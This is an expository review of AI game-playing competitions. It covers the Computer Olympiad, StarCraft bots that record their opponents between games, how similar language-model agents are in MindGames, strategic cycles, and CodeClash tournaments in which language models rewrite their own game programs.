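The Computer Olympiad is an annual event with separate tournaments for many board games. *The 2025 Computer Olympiad* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) lists fourteen results. One program, Athénan, won nine of the fourteen titles, each under a different name, which makes the winners look more varied than they were. It won as BB-8 at backgammon, R2D2 at Breakthrough, Zoe-A at international draughts and Clank at Lines of Action.

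Athénan learns each game by playing itself, without human expertise. It keeps extending the most promising line of play until it reaches the end of the game, and uses every position it searched to learn to estimate who is winning. Its main rival, MiniZero, also learns from self-play but searches differently and is closer to DeepMind's AlphaZero. In addition to estimating who is winning, MiniZero has an output for choosing which moves to examine.

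The nine titles are good evidence that one general method can master many games. They are weak evidence that it beats a wide range of alternatives, because eight of the nine tournaments had only two entrants. MiniZero was the only opponent in seven of those, and the two programs together accounted for 22 of about 35 entries. Participation had fallen that year, probably because technical problems delayed the event until just before Christmas and the replacement software was awkward to use. (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, who built Athénan, also organised the event.)

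Athénan finished last of three in Connect6 and in a version of Gomoku, two games in which players try to place stones in a row. MiniZero, whose builders had given it specific information about threats in these games, won both. With more entrants, specialised knowledge might also have proved an advantage in other games.

### StarCraft: different plans, shared code

StarCraft has shown more variety. Players gather resources, build bases and raise armies, all at the same time, so each has to decide how much to spend on fighting now and how much on growing first. The bots have made this choice in very different ways:

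- *Early attack.* In 2015, ZZZKBot gave up almost all economic growth and sent a wave of cheap units within the first few minutes of every game. Its games averaged 6 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 14:38 for the whole tournament.
- *Fast expansion.* The 2015 winner, tscmoo, had many strategies. In an exhibition match against an expert, it opened a second base early and in one game reached three.
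- *Long build-up.* By 2023, a bot called Dragon was winning by slowly pushing its opponents back, while another, Stardust, preferred a single large attack.

The descriptions of Dragon and Stardust come from *AIIDE 2023*, which compares how long each bot's wins and losses took. A bot that wins quickly and loses slowly is probably attacking early, while the opposite pattern suggests a more patient strategy. This is an easy way to measure behaviour because it needs only the results file.

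A player also chooses one of three races, Zerg, Protoss or Terran, which have different units and buildings. According to the organisers' report on the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015), that year's 22 entrants had the most even spread of races so far, after several years with few Zerg bots. UAlbertaBot became the first bot to let the game choose its race at random, so opponents couldn't prepare for a particular race. In 2017, the top three bots each played a different race and finished within two percentage points of one another.

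This variety is surprising given how much code the bots share, much of it from UAlbertaBot. Čertický and colleagues give several examples. Overkill was based on UAlbertaBot, and KillAll was based on Overkill. A 13-person team built cpac from UAlbertaBot and Steamhammer, which was also based on UAlbertaBot. MegaBot contains three older bots and chooses one of them to play each game.

LetaBot started from UAlbertaBot's code but ended up with a different strategy. UAlbertaBot attacked early with all three races. LetaBot played Terran, planned its troop movements with a tree search and took its build orders from articles on a website for human players.

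But bots that share code can also share its mistakes. UAlbertaBot decides whether to fight or retreat by simulating the battle. In a 2015 match against the human expert, the simulator didn't account for an upgrade that let enemy units shoot further, and the bot repeatedly walked its soldiers into range. Any descendant that kept this part of the program would have made the same mistake, even if its overall plan was different. The contest reports don't show whether any did.

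Bots can also share a weakness without sharing code, because nobody has dealt with it. ZZZKBot attacked early and finished second in 2015 because few bots could defend with their workers, which is often necessary against such an attack. The organisers doubted that it would do as well once everyone knew its strategy. It came second again in 2016 and won in 2017, although by then it chose among four kinds of early attack.

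Expert players who watched the games told Čertický and colleagues that the bots were moving towards a more "standard" style. Early bots often had a single plan, such as a quick attack. Later ones had several openings and could play a long game. This trend could make the bots more alike even as each one uses more strategies. A count of strategies per tournament would not distinguish these two changes unless it also recorded which bots used each strategy.

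### Language models: similar words, different play

The MindGames organisers tried to measure similarity between language-model agents from their answers. They studied the final-stage entrants in the small-model division, in four steps:

1. They passed each answer through an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (1,536 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
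2. For each agent in each game, they averaged the lists for all its answers.
3. They compared every pair of averages by *cosine similarity*, which is (a · b) / (|a| |b|) for two lists a and b. It equals 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. They looked for groups of agents with high similarity.

The results varied by game:

| Game | Similarity between agents |
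|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | The top three clustered tightly; lower-ranked agents differed from them |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Every pair above 0.8 |
| Codenames | High for all agents |
| Secret Mafia | The top four split into two groups |

*MINDGAMES* suggests that winning strategies in Blotto fall in a narrow range, while Secret Mafia allows several successful styles. The top three Blotto teams may therefore have reached similar play even though they built their agents differently. In2AI and RLGaming trained theirs by different methods, while STARS left its model unchanged but let it write and run code.

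However, the method has serious limits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, In2AI won almost every game and RLGaming's agent won almost none, yet their answers had a similarity score above 0.8. Very different strategies can produce similar text in this game because it has only two moves and a fixed way of writing them.

Averaging also removes the order of the answers and what prompted them. Suppose one agent copies its opponent's last move and another chooses at random. If both cooperate half the time, their average answers will be about the same, although only the first responds to its opponent.

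In Blotto, *MINDGAMES* names two lower-ranked agents as different from the leaders, but one of them, Odyssean, forfeited nearly every game, so its answers may have stood out because they were invalid. The other, Corleone, is better evidence that weak Blotto play differs from strong play, because it made legal moves and almost always lost to opponents that also made legal moves.

In Secret Mafia, Tungsten's agent formed one group and the other three agents formed the second. Agents in this game have to speak as well as vote, so the measure may reflect tone as much as strategy. Tone can also be strategic, and one team programmed its agent to switch between four styles, including aggressive and withdrawn. But nearly all of the leaders' games contained errors, so the rankings are poor evidence that the two groups' styles were equally good.

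The teams converged most clearly in their choice of base model. Four of the five top performers in the small-model division used Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One team found it better than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in five of six conditions, and the division's size limit left few strong candidates. Even if each team chose well, most of the leading players might share blind spots because they used the same model.

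Their agents could still differ, because training and scaffolds change how a model plays. When language models write and revise their own programs, those programs may even become less alike, as they did over successive rounds of a contest called CodeClash.

### Are cycles most common at middling skill?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that in many games, strategies of middling strength should be the most varied, with little variety among the weakest and the strongest. They picture the strategies as a spinning top, in which height represents overall strength and width represents the number of strategies at that strength that beat each other in cycles.

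A player that loses to everyone can't be part of a cycle, and neither can a player that beats everyone. Players between these extremes are good at different things. One may handle early attacks well and another the endgame, so each can beat someone the other loses to.

To measure the width, Czarnecki and colleagues use *Nash clustering*. They calculate the equilibrium mix for all the players, as in the game-theoretic ratings described earlier, and put every player with a share of that mix in the first cluster. They then remove those players and repeat to find the next cluster. A cluster has many members when they counter one another and none is clearly best, and only one when a single player is enough at that level.

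Most of the players in that study were versions of the same search programs at different depths, so they weren't independently built. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, tested the idea on people, using records of more than a billion online games. They used Nash clustering and counted cycles of three, and both measures peaked at middle ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for people playing xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

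In the chess data, the peak was at ratings of roughly 1,300 to 1,700, where there are the most players. Sanjaya and colleagues think cycles may hold people back there, because learning to beat one kind of opponent can make a player worse against another. The overlap alone doesn't prove this, since there could be many other reasons why so many players have those ratings.

Tournament results support the theory in some games and not in others. Chess engines, which are far stronger than any person, fit it well. Their games from balanced positions mostly end in draws, and Stockfish has won twelve TCEC season titles in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

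The StarCraft bots also fit the theory, which predicts many different strategies of about equal strength at intermediate skill levels. In 2017, the bots played at the level of human amateurs, and a professional beat all three that he faced. Three bots with different races and plans finished close together.

But close results don't prove there were cycles. In 2015, UAlbertaBot won more than half its games against every other entrant, so no cycle can have included it. It still finished fourth, winning 80.2% of its games, because the three bots above it beat weak opponents more often. Different strengths can therefore change a ranking without any cycle.

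Variety may also persist at higher levels of StarCraft. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) examined many versions of DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, that were trained against one another. The number of cycles (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A) was strongly correlated with the players' strength, unlike in the board game Hex. This correlation doesn't fit a simple pattern in which variety peaks among mid-strength players.

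In Colonel Blotto, the three MindGames leaders played similar strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues' theory predicts this at the top of a game, but they found that Blotto was an exception, because its clusters kept growing as players became stronger. This makes sense, since any fixed division of the troops loses to some other division, so even a perfect player has to vary. The leaders therefore probably played alike because of a shared format or habit. If it was a habit, a newcomer could learn to exploit it.

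### Generating varied opponents on purpose

If cycles are common, an agent that trains against too few opponents can fail to improve overall, because it forgets how to beat earlier opponents as it learns to beat new ones. Sanjaya and colleagues simulated this by training new strategies against a limited number of older ones. Performance improved sharply once that number was large enough.

Researchers can produce variety deliberately instead of hoping that enough builders will think differently. *Quality diversity* methods search for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. The standard version divides possible behaviours into cells, makes random changes to existing solutions, and keeps the best solution found so far in each cell.

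This is difficult in a competitive game, because both a player's score and its behaviour depend on the opponent. A cat may score well only because the mouse was slow. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) improves GAME, an existing method that evolves the two sides in turn. Each generation of cats trains against 50 fixed mice, and the best and most varied cats then become the fixed opponents for the next generation of mice.

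The important decision is which 50 players to keep. The original version of GAME chose players whose matches looked different to an image-recognition model. Anne and colleagues hold a tournament instead:

1. All the surviving players, up to 1,000 of them, play each of the previous 50 opponents, which takes up to 50,000 matches.
2. For each player, the method puts those opponents in order, from the ones it does worst against to the ones it does best against.
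3. It sorts the players into 50 groups with similar orders.
4. It keeps the player with the highest average score from each group.

Players therefore count as different if they find different opponents difficult, even if their matches look alike. Anne and colleagues call this method Ranking. They compared it with the original method, random choice, and a second tournament method called Pareto, which favours a player if no other player does at least as well against every opponent. Each method had a budget of 1.5 million matches and ran 20 times on three simple games: Pong, a cat chasing a mouse, and two pursuers chasing two evaders.

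The table shows median results. Match scores range from 0 to 1, and a player wins if it gets more than 0.5.

| | Ranking | Pareto | Appearance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the best cat | 56.7% | 52.6% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Best available cat's score against the hardest mouse | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Kinds of challenge covered, cats | 58% | 56% | 48% | 55% |
| Kinds of challenge covered, left-hand Pong players | 40% | 46% | 54% | 52% |

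The second row is the most useful for testing. For every mouse in the comparison, the collection chosen by Ranking contained at least one cat that could catch it, provided that someone knew which cat to send. When the collection was chosen by appearance or at random, at least one mouse usually escaped every cat. Ranking also matched or beat the alternatives' win rates in the other two games, apart from tiny differences.

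But it didn't always produce a wider range of challenges. To measure coverage, Anne and colleagues grouped players from all four methods by how they ranked their opponents, then counted how many groups each method reached. Ranking was clearly ahead in the cat-and-mouse game but behind for one side in Pong. Methods with higher coverage also weren't reliably better at countering opponents.

Even the best collections were less varied than their size suggests. In a typical run, two or three well-chosen opponents were enough to defeat each of the 50 players at least once. Anne and colleagues suggest that the games may be too simple, or the players' neural networks too small, to support many different winning strategies.

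Choosing players for how different their matches looked worked about as well as choosing at random. This is a reason to be cautious about measuring diversity from surface features of play, as the MindGames embeddings do, although they compare text rather than images. The MindGames organisers could use the tournament method to choose their frozen reference players, by looking for entrants whose match results rank the same challengers differently. A new agent would then have to beat opponents that are difficult in different ways.

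## How do programmed bots learn about opponents between games?

A bot that can play several strategies has to choose one when it faces an unfamiliar opponent. Most strong StarCraft bots record which strategies they tried against each opponent and whether they worked. A bot reads these records before each game to pick an opening, and adds the result afterwards. Its code doesn't change during the tournament. This kind of learning is easy to study because the records are ordinary files that the organisers publish after the contest.

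### The contest's file memory

The AIIDE organisers had planned to let bots store data about opponents, but ran into technical problems, including network file locking. Under the *Revised Rules* for 2011, the server instead deleted all of the bots' saved data between rounds. In *Some comments*, a message about their plans for a later contest, the organisers proposed finishing every game in a round before starting the next round, so that no bot would gain from the schedule.

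GIST's *2023 Rules* (2023), written for a sister contest at a South Korean university that copied the AIIDE system, give each bot two folders on the server as memory, one to read from and one to write to.

1. Before a game, the server copies the bot's read folder to the machine that will run the game. In the first round this folder is empty.
2. During the game, the bot can read those files and save new ones.
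3. After the game, the server moves the new files to the bot's write folder, where the bot can't read them yet.
4. Once every bot has played every other bot on the current map, the server copies each write folder into the matching read folder and empties the write folder.
5. The next round begins on the next map, and each bot can now read its notes from all the earlier rounds.

The delay keeps bots from gaining an advantage by playing late in a round. Two bots meet only once per round, so notes about an opponent are useless until they meet again. But a bot can also learn general lessons, such as that its early attack fails on a certain map, which could help it against other opponents in the same round. If bots could read their notes at once, one with many games late in the round would have more lessons to draw on than one that played early. With the delay, every bot enters round 50 with notes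 from exactly 49 rounds.

A bot loses its earlier notes if it saves a new file under the same name, because the new file replaces the old one. GIST therefore advises builders to keep one file per opponent and update the running totals in it after each game. Saving a separate file for every game also works, but reading thousands of files can take so long that the bot loses on time.

Builders may also supply data they prepared in advance, which goes in a third folder. A bot can therefore start the tournament with a lot of information about an opponent.

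### Choosing a strategy as a bandit problem

Picking a strategy from past results is an example of a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different unknown rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Playing a doubtful machine may lose money, but a gambler who never tries it may miss the best one.

A well-known rule for this problem is UCB1. It gives each strategy a score and plays the one with the highest:

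score = w/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of games the bot has played with that strategy against this opponent, w is how many of them it won, and N is its total number of games against the opponent. The first term is the strategy's win rate so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the bot uses the strategy more and slowly grows while the bot uses others. The bot tries any strategy it has not yet used against this opponent before choosing by the formula.

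The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that a strategy's true win rate exceeds its observed rate by more than a margin e is at most exp(−2ne²). If e equals the bonus, this chance is at most 1/N⁴. The score is therefore an optimistic estimate of the true win rate, which is very unlikely to be higher.

Suppose a bot has played 20 games against one opponent:

| Opening | Games | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
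|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

UCB1 chooses C, although C has lost both its games, because two games are little evidence of how strong C is. C would have to lose twice more before UCB1 switched to B.

If the true win rates stay fixed, the number of games in which UCB1 picks an inferior strategy grows only in proportion to the logarithm of N. But in a tournament the rates often change, because the opponent may be learning too.

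### What AIUR learned in 2015

AIUR finished fifth of 22 bots in the 2015 contest. It could play six strategies, and *AIUR learning results from AIIDE 2015* lists how often it used each one against every opponent. These are its 90 games against tscmoo, the eventual winner:

| Strategy | Games | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 55 | 38% |
| Defensive | 16 | 25% |
| Macro (a long build-up) | 6 | 0% |
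| Cheese (a surprise attack) | 5 | 0% |
| Fast expansion | 5 | 0% |
| Rush | 3 | 0% |
| All | 90 | 28% |

At these rates, AIUR would have won 10–11% of the games if it had used all six equally often. Its notes therefore seem to have nearly tripled its wins against the strongest bot in the tournament.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of learning, because AIUR barely tested the strategies it rejected. A strategy that wins 38% of its games will lose three in a row about a quarter of the time, so rush could have been as good as aggressive. The four rejected strategies lost 19 games between them, so it is very unlikely that all four were that good. But if each had a true win rate of 15%, they would lose 19 in a row about one time in twenty. An even mixture of all the strategies would then have won about 20% of its games, and AIUR's gain from learning would be 7 percentage points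 instead of 17.

UCB1 would have tested the four losing strategies more often. After 90 games, 2 ln N is almost exactly 9, so the bonus is 3/√n. Aggressive scores 0.38 + 0.40 ≈ 0.79 and rush scores 0 + 1.73, so UCB1 would choose rush for game 91. If the observed win rates were the true ones, UCB1 would have spent about 41 of the 90 games on the losing strategies and won only about 18% of all its games. AIUR won more because it gave up on those strategies quickly.

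Giving up on a strategy quickly can also be a mistake, as it apparently was against LetaBot. AIUR kept separate records for maps with two, three and four starting positions. With rush, it won all 17 of its games on two-player maps and 97% of 38 games on four-player maps. On three-player maps it tried rush once, lost, and never used it again. It won 33% of its games on those maps, compared with more than 80% on the others. Rush may have been worse on three-player maps, but one game is too few to tell. Combining the records from all the maps would have given AIUR a good reason to try rush again.

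How much AIUR could learn depended on the opponent. It used its defensive strategy against ZZZKBot's early attacks in 73 of 90 games and won 41% of those. It lost all 17 games in which it tried anything else. Against OpprimoBot, one of the weaker entrants, AIUR had nothing to learn because every strategy won every game.

The effect is also visible across the whole tournament. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition report for 2015 says AIUR's win rate rose from 63% after round 20 to 73% after round 90. These are running totals, so AIUR must have won about 76% of its games after round 20. (AIUR's own files put its final win rate at 71%, so they apparently counted a few wins as losses.)

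The length of the tournament therefore influenced the ranking. Overkill, which also learned, overtook UAlbertaBot for third place in the second half. UAlbertaBot did not learn that year. The organisers note that stopping after as many games as in 2014 would have reversed third and fourth place, as well as first and second. Both pairs were statistical ties, so luck could also have decided their order. But when only some players learn, the length of a tournament affects what it measures.

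The notes a bot keeps on its opponents also matter outside the tournament. In its exhibition match against a human expert, tscmoo lost two games in a row with defences that failed in similar ways. The organiser blamed himself because he had forgotten to copy the bot's notes after the first game.

Bots can test strategies before a tournament instead of during it. *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot called SCV that did this for microRTS, a simplified strategy game built for research. SCV had 385 strategies, each using a group of up to four simple scripts that voted on what each unit should do. In training, it tested all of them against a set of known opponents on several maps. During a match, it guessed every 100 game cycles which type of opponent it faced and switched to the strategy with the best record against that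 type. SCV could therefore adapt during its first game against a new opponent, if that opponent resembled one it had trained against. It did very well on standard maps like those in its training but struggled on the unusual maps that the organisers had kept secret.

### When the opponents learn too

In later contests, most bots kept records of past games. Steamhammer, a Zerg bot by Jay Scott, has one of the largest repertoires. Its files from the 2022 contest cover its last 200 games against each of ten opponents and contain 153 different openings.

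| Opponent in 2022 | Openings Steamhammer used | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| BananaBrain | 65 | 12% |
| Stardust | 58 | 18% |
| Microwave | 18 | 74% |
| UAlbertaBot | 1 | 96% |

Steamhammer experimented most against opponents it was losing to. Against BananaBrain, it found no opening that won even a third of the time. The search was more useful against Stardust, where an opening based on flying units won 47% of its 34 games, though it first appears more than halfway through the record. Against Microwave, Steamhammer found a new opening so late that it could use it only eight more times, and it won all eight games. A large repertoire makes such discoveries possible but delays them, because there are many poor openings to try first.

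Some of this knowledge came from Scott. He gave Steamhammer hints about which openings to try against certain opponents and loaded the previous year's notes for Dragon. Against UAlbertaBot, he turned experimentation off and made the bot repeat its best known opening, a heavily defensive one, because experimenting would probably have lost games. Steamhammer's win rates therefore reflect both what it learned in the tournament and what its builder already knew.

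The 2023 contest had nine entrants and 290 rounds. *AIIDE 2023* includes the notes of several of them. Dragon had just seven openings and settled on different ones for different opponents:

| Opponent in 2023 | Dragon's most-used opening | Games with it | Won with it | Won overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurpleWave | Infantry | 202 of 288 | 56% | 51% |
| Steamhammer | Late attack with workers | 171 of 288 | 44% | 34% |
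| Microwave | Massed vultures (fast raiding vehicles) | 224 of 286 | 50% | 44% |
| InfestedArtosis | Massed vultures | 226 of 290 | 85% | 78% |

Dragon's games against Steamhammer are the clearest case of two bots adapting to each other. Dragon lost a series of games, then found that a late attack with its workers succeeded. Steamhammer eventually switched to an opening that beat the attack. Dragon began losing again, searched for a weakness in the new opening, and the process repeated. Dragon's 44% win rate with the worker attack obscures this pattern because it averages periods when the attack worked well with periods when Steamhammer had an answer.

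Steamhammer and McRave had a similar contest for fourth place. Steamhammer led their games at first, then McRave learned to beat it, and Steamhammer learned to counter McRave only late in the tournament. They split their games almost evenly, and Steamhammer finished ahead overall by 50.11% to 49.81%.

In these conditions, old results can mislead a bot about what will work now. Steamhammer and Microwave kept only their latest 200 games against each opponent, which limits how long an outdated result can affect them. If they kept fewer, they would track a changing opponent more closely but have fewer games for judging each opening. Microwave tried 60 openings against BananaBrain, so even 200 games would average only about three per opening.

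InfestedArtosis, which finished last, kept improving for longer than any other bot. Its running win rate rose by 3.1 points after round 100, to a final 8.28%, so it must have won about 10% of its games after round 100, compared with about 5% before. It learned separately which opening to play, which units to build next, and whether to add a fixed defence. Against Protoss opponents it had four openings and four unit mixes, so it had to estimate eight win rates instead of one for each of the 16 combinations. But it could miss an opening that works only with one particular mix.

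The win rates of Stardust, PurpleWave and UAlbertaBot mostly fell over the same tournament, but this doesn't mean that they played worse. Every win is another bot's loss, so the average win rate is always 50%, and a slow-learning bot's win rate will fall if the others learn faster. UAlbertaBot's rate declined even though it kept records that year and tried 11 openings.

For the same reason, a rising win rate can't measure how much memory helps a bot. Running the same tournament with and without memory would be a better test. This can be done with a modified version of *Tournament Manager Software for StarCraft AI Competitions*, the program that runs the games, which has a setting that stops bots from reading their earlier notes. Any change in the ranking larger than chance would produce would then come from learning.

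### Did Stardust need to learn?

Stardust, the strongest bot of recent years, began without any memory of past games. *AIIDE 2020* (2020) examined the files that the 13 entrants had saved by the end of that contest. Eleven had saved something, from Dragon's one-line results to BananaBrain's records of the map, both players' strategies and the length of the game. Stardust, which came first, and EggBot, which came last, had saved nothing.

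Stardust won with a small range of ground units that it controlled extremely well. Its author, Bruce Nielsen, had used opening learning in an earlier bot, Locutus, but came to see it as a crutch that let him put off basic work, such as defending workers and reacting to what scouts saw. It also caused embarrassing losses when Locutus tried openings that suit only special situations. PurpleWave finished second, and its author agreed that execution mattered more than strategy. He thought one to three excellent openings were enough at that level if the bot reacted well during the game.

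Nielsen also warned that the lack of variation left Stardust "extremely vulnerable to being countered", especially now that other builders could download it and practise against it. This may have happened to Iron, an earlier bot that won in 2016 without learning, then slipped down the ranking until it finished eighth in 2019 with under half its games won. Its rivals may have learned to counter it or become better in general.

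But Stardust didn't decline the next year. Memorial University, where the contest's main organiser works, published the 2021 results, in which Stardust won 1,291 of 1,350 games, or 95.63%. BananaBrain, the runner-up, had 150 rounds to adapt and won 24 of its games against Stardust. Steamhammer and Microwave won none of theirs. The results show that the other bots' notes helped them very little against Stardust, since learning to choose among openings can't help a bot if they all lose. It's unclear whether Stardust was keeping notes by then, or how much learning contributed to its win rate.

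By 2023 Stardust did some learning and varied its play more. McRave recorded 15 patterns in Stardust's openings and early build-up, plus some games it couldn't classify. Yet Stardust's win rate gradually fell after round 50, and BananaBrain passed it at about round 145. *AIIDE 2023* gives final win rates of 84.54% for BananaBrain and 83.43% for Stardust. Stardust won 52% of the games between them, but BananaBrain finished ahead because it lost less often to weaker bots. It won 97% of its games against Steamhammer and 99% against UAlbertaBot, while Stardust won 92% and 91%.

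These are the latest detailed results. The home page of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2024) lists the 2024 contest as finished but gives no scores. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, September 2026) still used Stardust as the top human-written opponent in a test of bots written by language models. A follow-up, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, October 2026), reported that bots written by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Each model had only an hour to write its bot.

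### Opening books in chess

Chess programmers met the same problem earlier. A chess program often starts a game from an *opening book*, a stored collection of good first moves, and calculates only once the position is no longer in the book. If the book leads to a bad position and the program always makes the same choices, an opponent can win the same game again and again. Builders used to search rivals' programs for such sequences of moves and prepare to play them.

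In the 1990s, Robert Hyatt's chess program Crafty began to correct its opening book automatically. When a game left the book, Crafty recorded its own assessment of the position over roughly the next ten moves. It then became less likely to choose book moves that had led to poor assessments and more likely to choose those that had led to good ones.

This gives a program more information per game than most StarCraft bots get. A win or a loss may have little to do with the opening. An assessment made soon after the opening is more specific, so one game may be enough to reject a bad line. AIUR needed something similar on three-player maps against LetaBot, where it couldn't tell whether rush was a bad choice or had just lost one unlucky game. However, Crafty's method relies on the program's own evaluation of positions. If that evaluation is wrong about a type of position, the program will keep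 choosing openings that lead to it, or keep avoiding good ones.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the danger of being predicted

Rock-paper-scissors is purely a game of prediction. In 1999, Darse Billings of the University of Alberta held a programming contest for the game. Matches lasted 1,000 turns, and both programs could see every earlier move in the match.

In rock-paper-scissors, random play breaks even on average against any opponent, including one that always plays rock. Billings added some weak, predictable programs to the field, so a random player was unlikely to win the tournament. To do well, a program had to find patterns in its opponents' moves and act on them, which made its own moves more predictable.

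Suppose your program notices that its opponent usually plays rock after losing, so it plays paper after the opponent loses. If the opponent's program works this out, it can play scissors instead. Your program could expect that and play rock, the opponent could respond with paper, and your program could then play scissors. Because there are only three moves, your program's choices return to paper after three levels of reasoning, and nothing in the game shows which level is right.

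The winner, Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, tried all the levels. It had several ways of predicting the opponent's next move, and for each prediction it considered the three possible replies. It also applied the same methods to its own past moves, to work out what an opponent using them would expect. It tracked how well each option would have done so far and played the best one. It was in effect solving a bandit problem, but it had a great advantage over StarCraft bots because after each turn it could calculate what every option would have scored, including those it hadn't used. One option was to play randomly, in case an opponent could out-predict all the others.

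A bot that predicts its opponent's moves can lose heavily if the opponent changes strategy. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A bot that always plays paper can expect to win 50 turns in 100 and lose 25, a net gain of 25. But an opponent that notices can switch to scissors and win all 100. If the bot instead plays paper on a randomly chosen 20% of turns and picks at random on the rest, its expected gain falls to 5 per 100 turns and its worst expected loss falls to 20. Mixing in random moves therefore reduces the gain and the possible loss by the same factor. To improve the ratio between them, the bot has to notice quickly when the opponent has changed and go back to picking at random.

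A StarCraft bot gets that warning slowly, since it meets each opponent only once a round. It also has no simple random strategy that guarantees an even result. But being predictable is less dangerous in StarCraft than in rock-paper-scissors, where every move has a perfect counter, because a StarCraft opponent has to know a counter and carry it out well. Steamhammer could use the same opening 200 times in a row against UAlbertaBot because none of UAlbertaBot's attacks reliably beat it. Steamhammer lost games by repeating itself against Dragon, which had an opening that Steamhammer handled badly.

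## Do language-model agents improve from one round to the next?

A language-model agent can improve during a tournament in three ways:

- It can *adapt within a game*, by reading the earlier moves before it chooses the next one.
- It can *carry notes between games*, as StarCraft bots do when they record which openings have worked.
- It can *rewrite its own player between rounds*, so that a different program enters the next round.

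Whether an agent adapts within a game, uses notes or is rewritten, the weights of the underlying model usually stay fixed, and only the text or code around the model changes. Some models do adapt within repeated Prisoner's Dilemma matches. The evidence on notes and rewriting is more mixed.

### Learning from earlier games

Experience helps some models much more than others. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tested models on 20 unfamiliar games over several episodes. In one, the agent chooses dishes for a king and has to work out what he likes. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and average scores, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max improved most between episodes. The stronger models guessed the hidden rules, tested their guesses and changed them when the results didn't fit. Weaker models sometimes repeated actions that had stopped working. They also changed several things at once, which made it unclear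 which change had mattered.

Learning is harder when the other players are adjusting too. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) had groups play the same coordination game repeatedly. Members couldn't see one another and got feedback only about the group as a whole. Groups of people reliably improved, while groups of language models usually stayed at the same level over ten games and sometimes got worse.

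### CodeClash: fifteen rounds of rewriting

In the CodeClash tournaments, language models write programs that play games for them, and revise those programs after every round. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in six games, or arenas. These include poker, a tank battle called RoboCode, and Core War, in which two programs share a simulated computer and try to crash each other.

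Each round starts with an edit phase, in which each model can take up to 30 steps to change its code, run tests or read files. The two models' programs then play each other many times, and the one with the higher score wins the round. Afterwards the system copies the match logs into both models' folders. A model can't read its opponent's code, and it carries nothing over from earlier rounds except what it wrote into its own files.

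The eight models form 28 pairs, and each pair played ten 15-round tournaments in each of the six arenas, for a total of 1,680 tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, winning 69.9% of its tournaments, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 close behind. No model led in every arena, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fourth at poker.

Models that lost a round usually lost the next one too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. o3 won 65% of all its rounds and 26% of those that followed a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model won it less than 10% of the time.

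Yang, Lieret and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't reconsider a failing strategy. But a loss is also a sign that the model wrote a weak program in this tournament or met a strong opponent, and both tend to persist from round to round. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had won every round in 71% of its tournaments and lost every round in the others. It would still have won 71% of its rounds, but it would never have come back from a loss. Each round combines many games, so two programs that nobody edited would produce the same winner almost every time. A comeback rate of nearly a third therefore suggests that the edits affected the results, though it doesn't show whether the loser improved its program or the winner broke something in its own.

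The models' working habits are better evidence of poor learning. GPT-5 judged, for each round, whether anything the model had read or tested could justify its edits, and three of the researchers checked its judgments on 100 rounds. The two Claude Sonnet models usually had such a justification. Every other model lacked one in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 lacked one in almost 80%. Many models read only the first lines of a log, or just calculated their win rate in the last round.

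Some models also gave unsupported explanations for their losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 17% of rounds overall, and in 46% of rounds of BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 20%.

Yet o3 finished third with mostly ungrounded and untested edits. It may have done well because it changed only about 51 lines per round, compared with more than 400 for the Claude models, and a small edit is less likely to damage a working program. This is speculative, since Yang, Lieret and colleagues found no general link between a model's editing style and its win rate.

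Models made little use of their freedom to keep notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament, but didn't reuse 18 of them in later rounds.

In BattleSnake, the programs that a model wrote in separate tournaments also became less alike as the rounds went on. The researchers measured this by comparing the text of its ten programs at the same round of ten tournaments against the same opponent. They describe the change as creativity, and some of it may be adaptation, since the opponent's program also developed differently in each tournament. But any series of unrelated edits, even useless ones, will make ten copies of a program less similar.

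### How far current models have moved on

CodeClash became known for the models' losses to human programmers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't win a single round against an expert's bot. In a later test, models had to climb a ladder of human-written programs, with 58 for the strategy game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and none reached the top of either. (The paper calls GPT-5 mini's 57th place in RobotRumble the best result. The order of the models fits the main leaderboard much better if first place is the top, which would make Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43rd place the best.)

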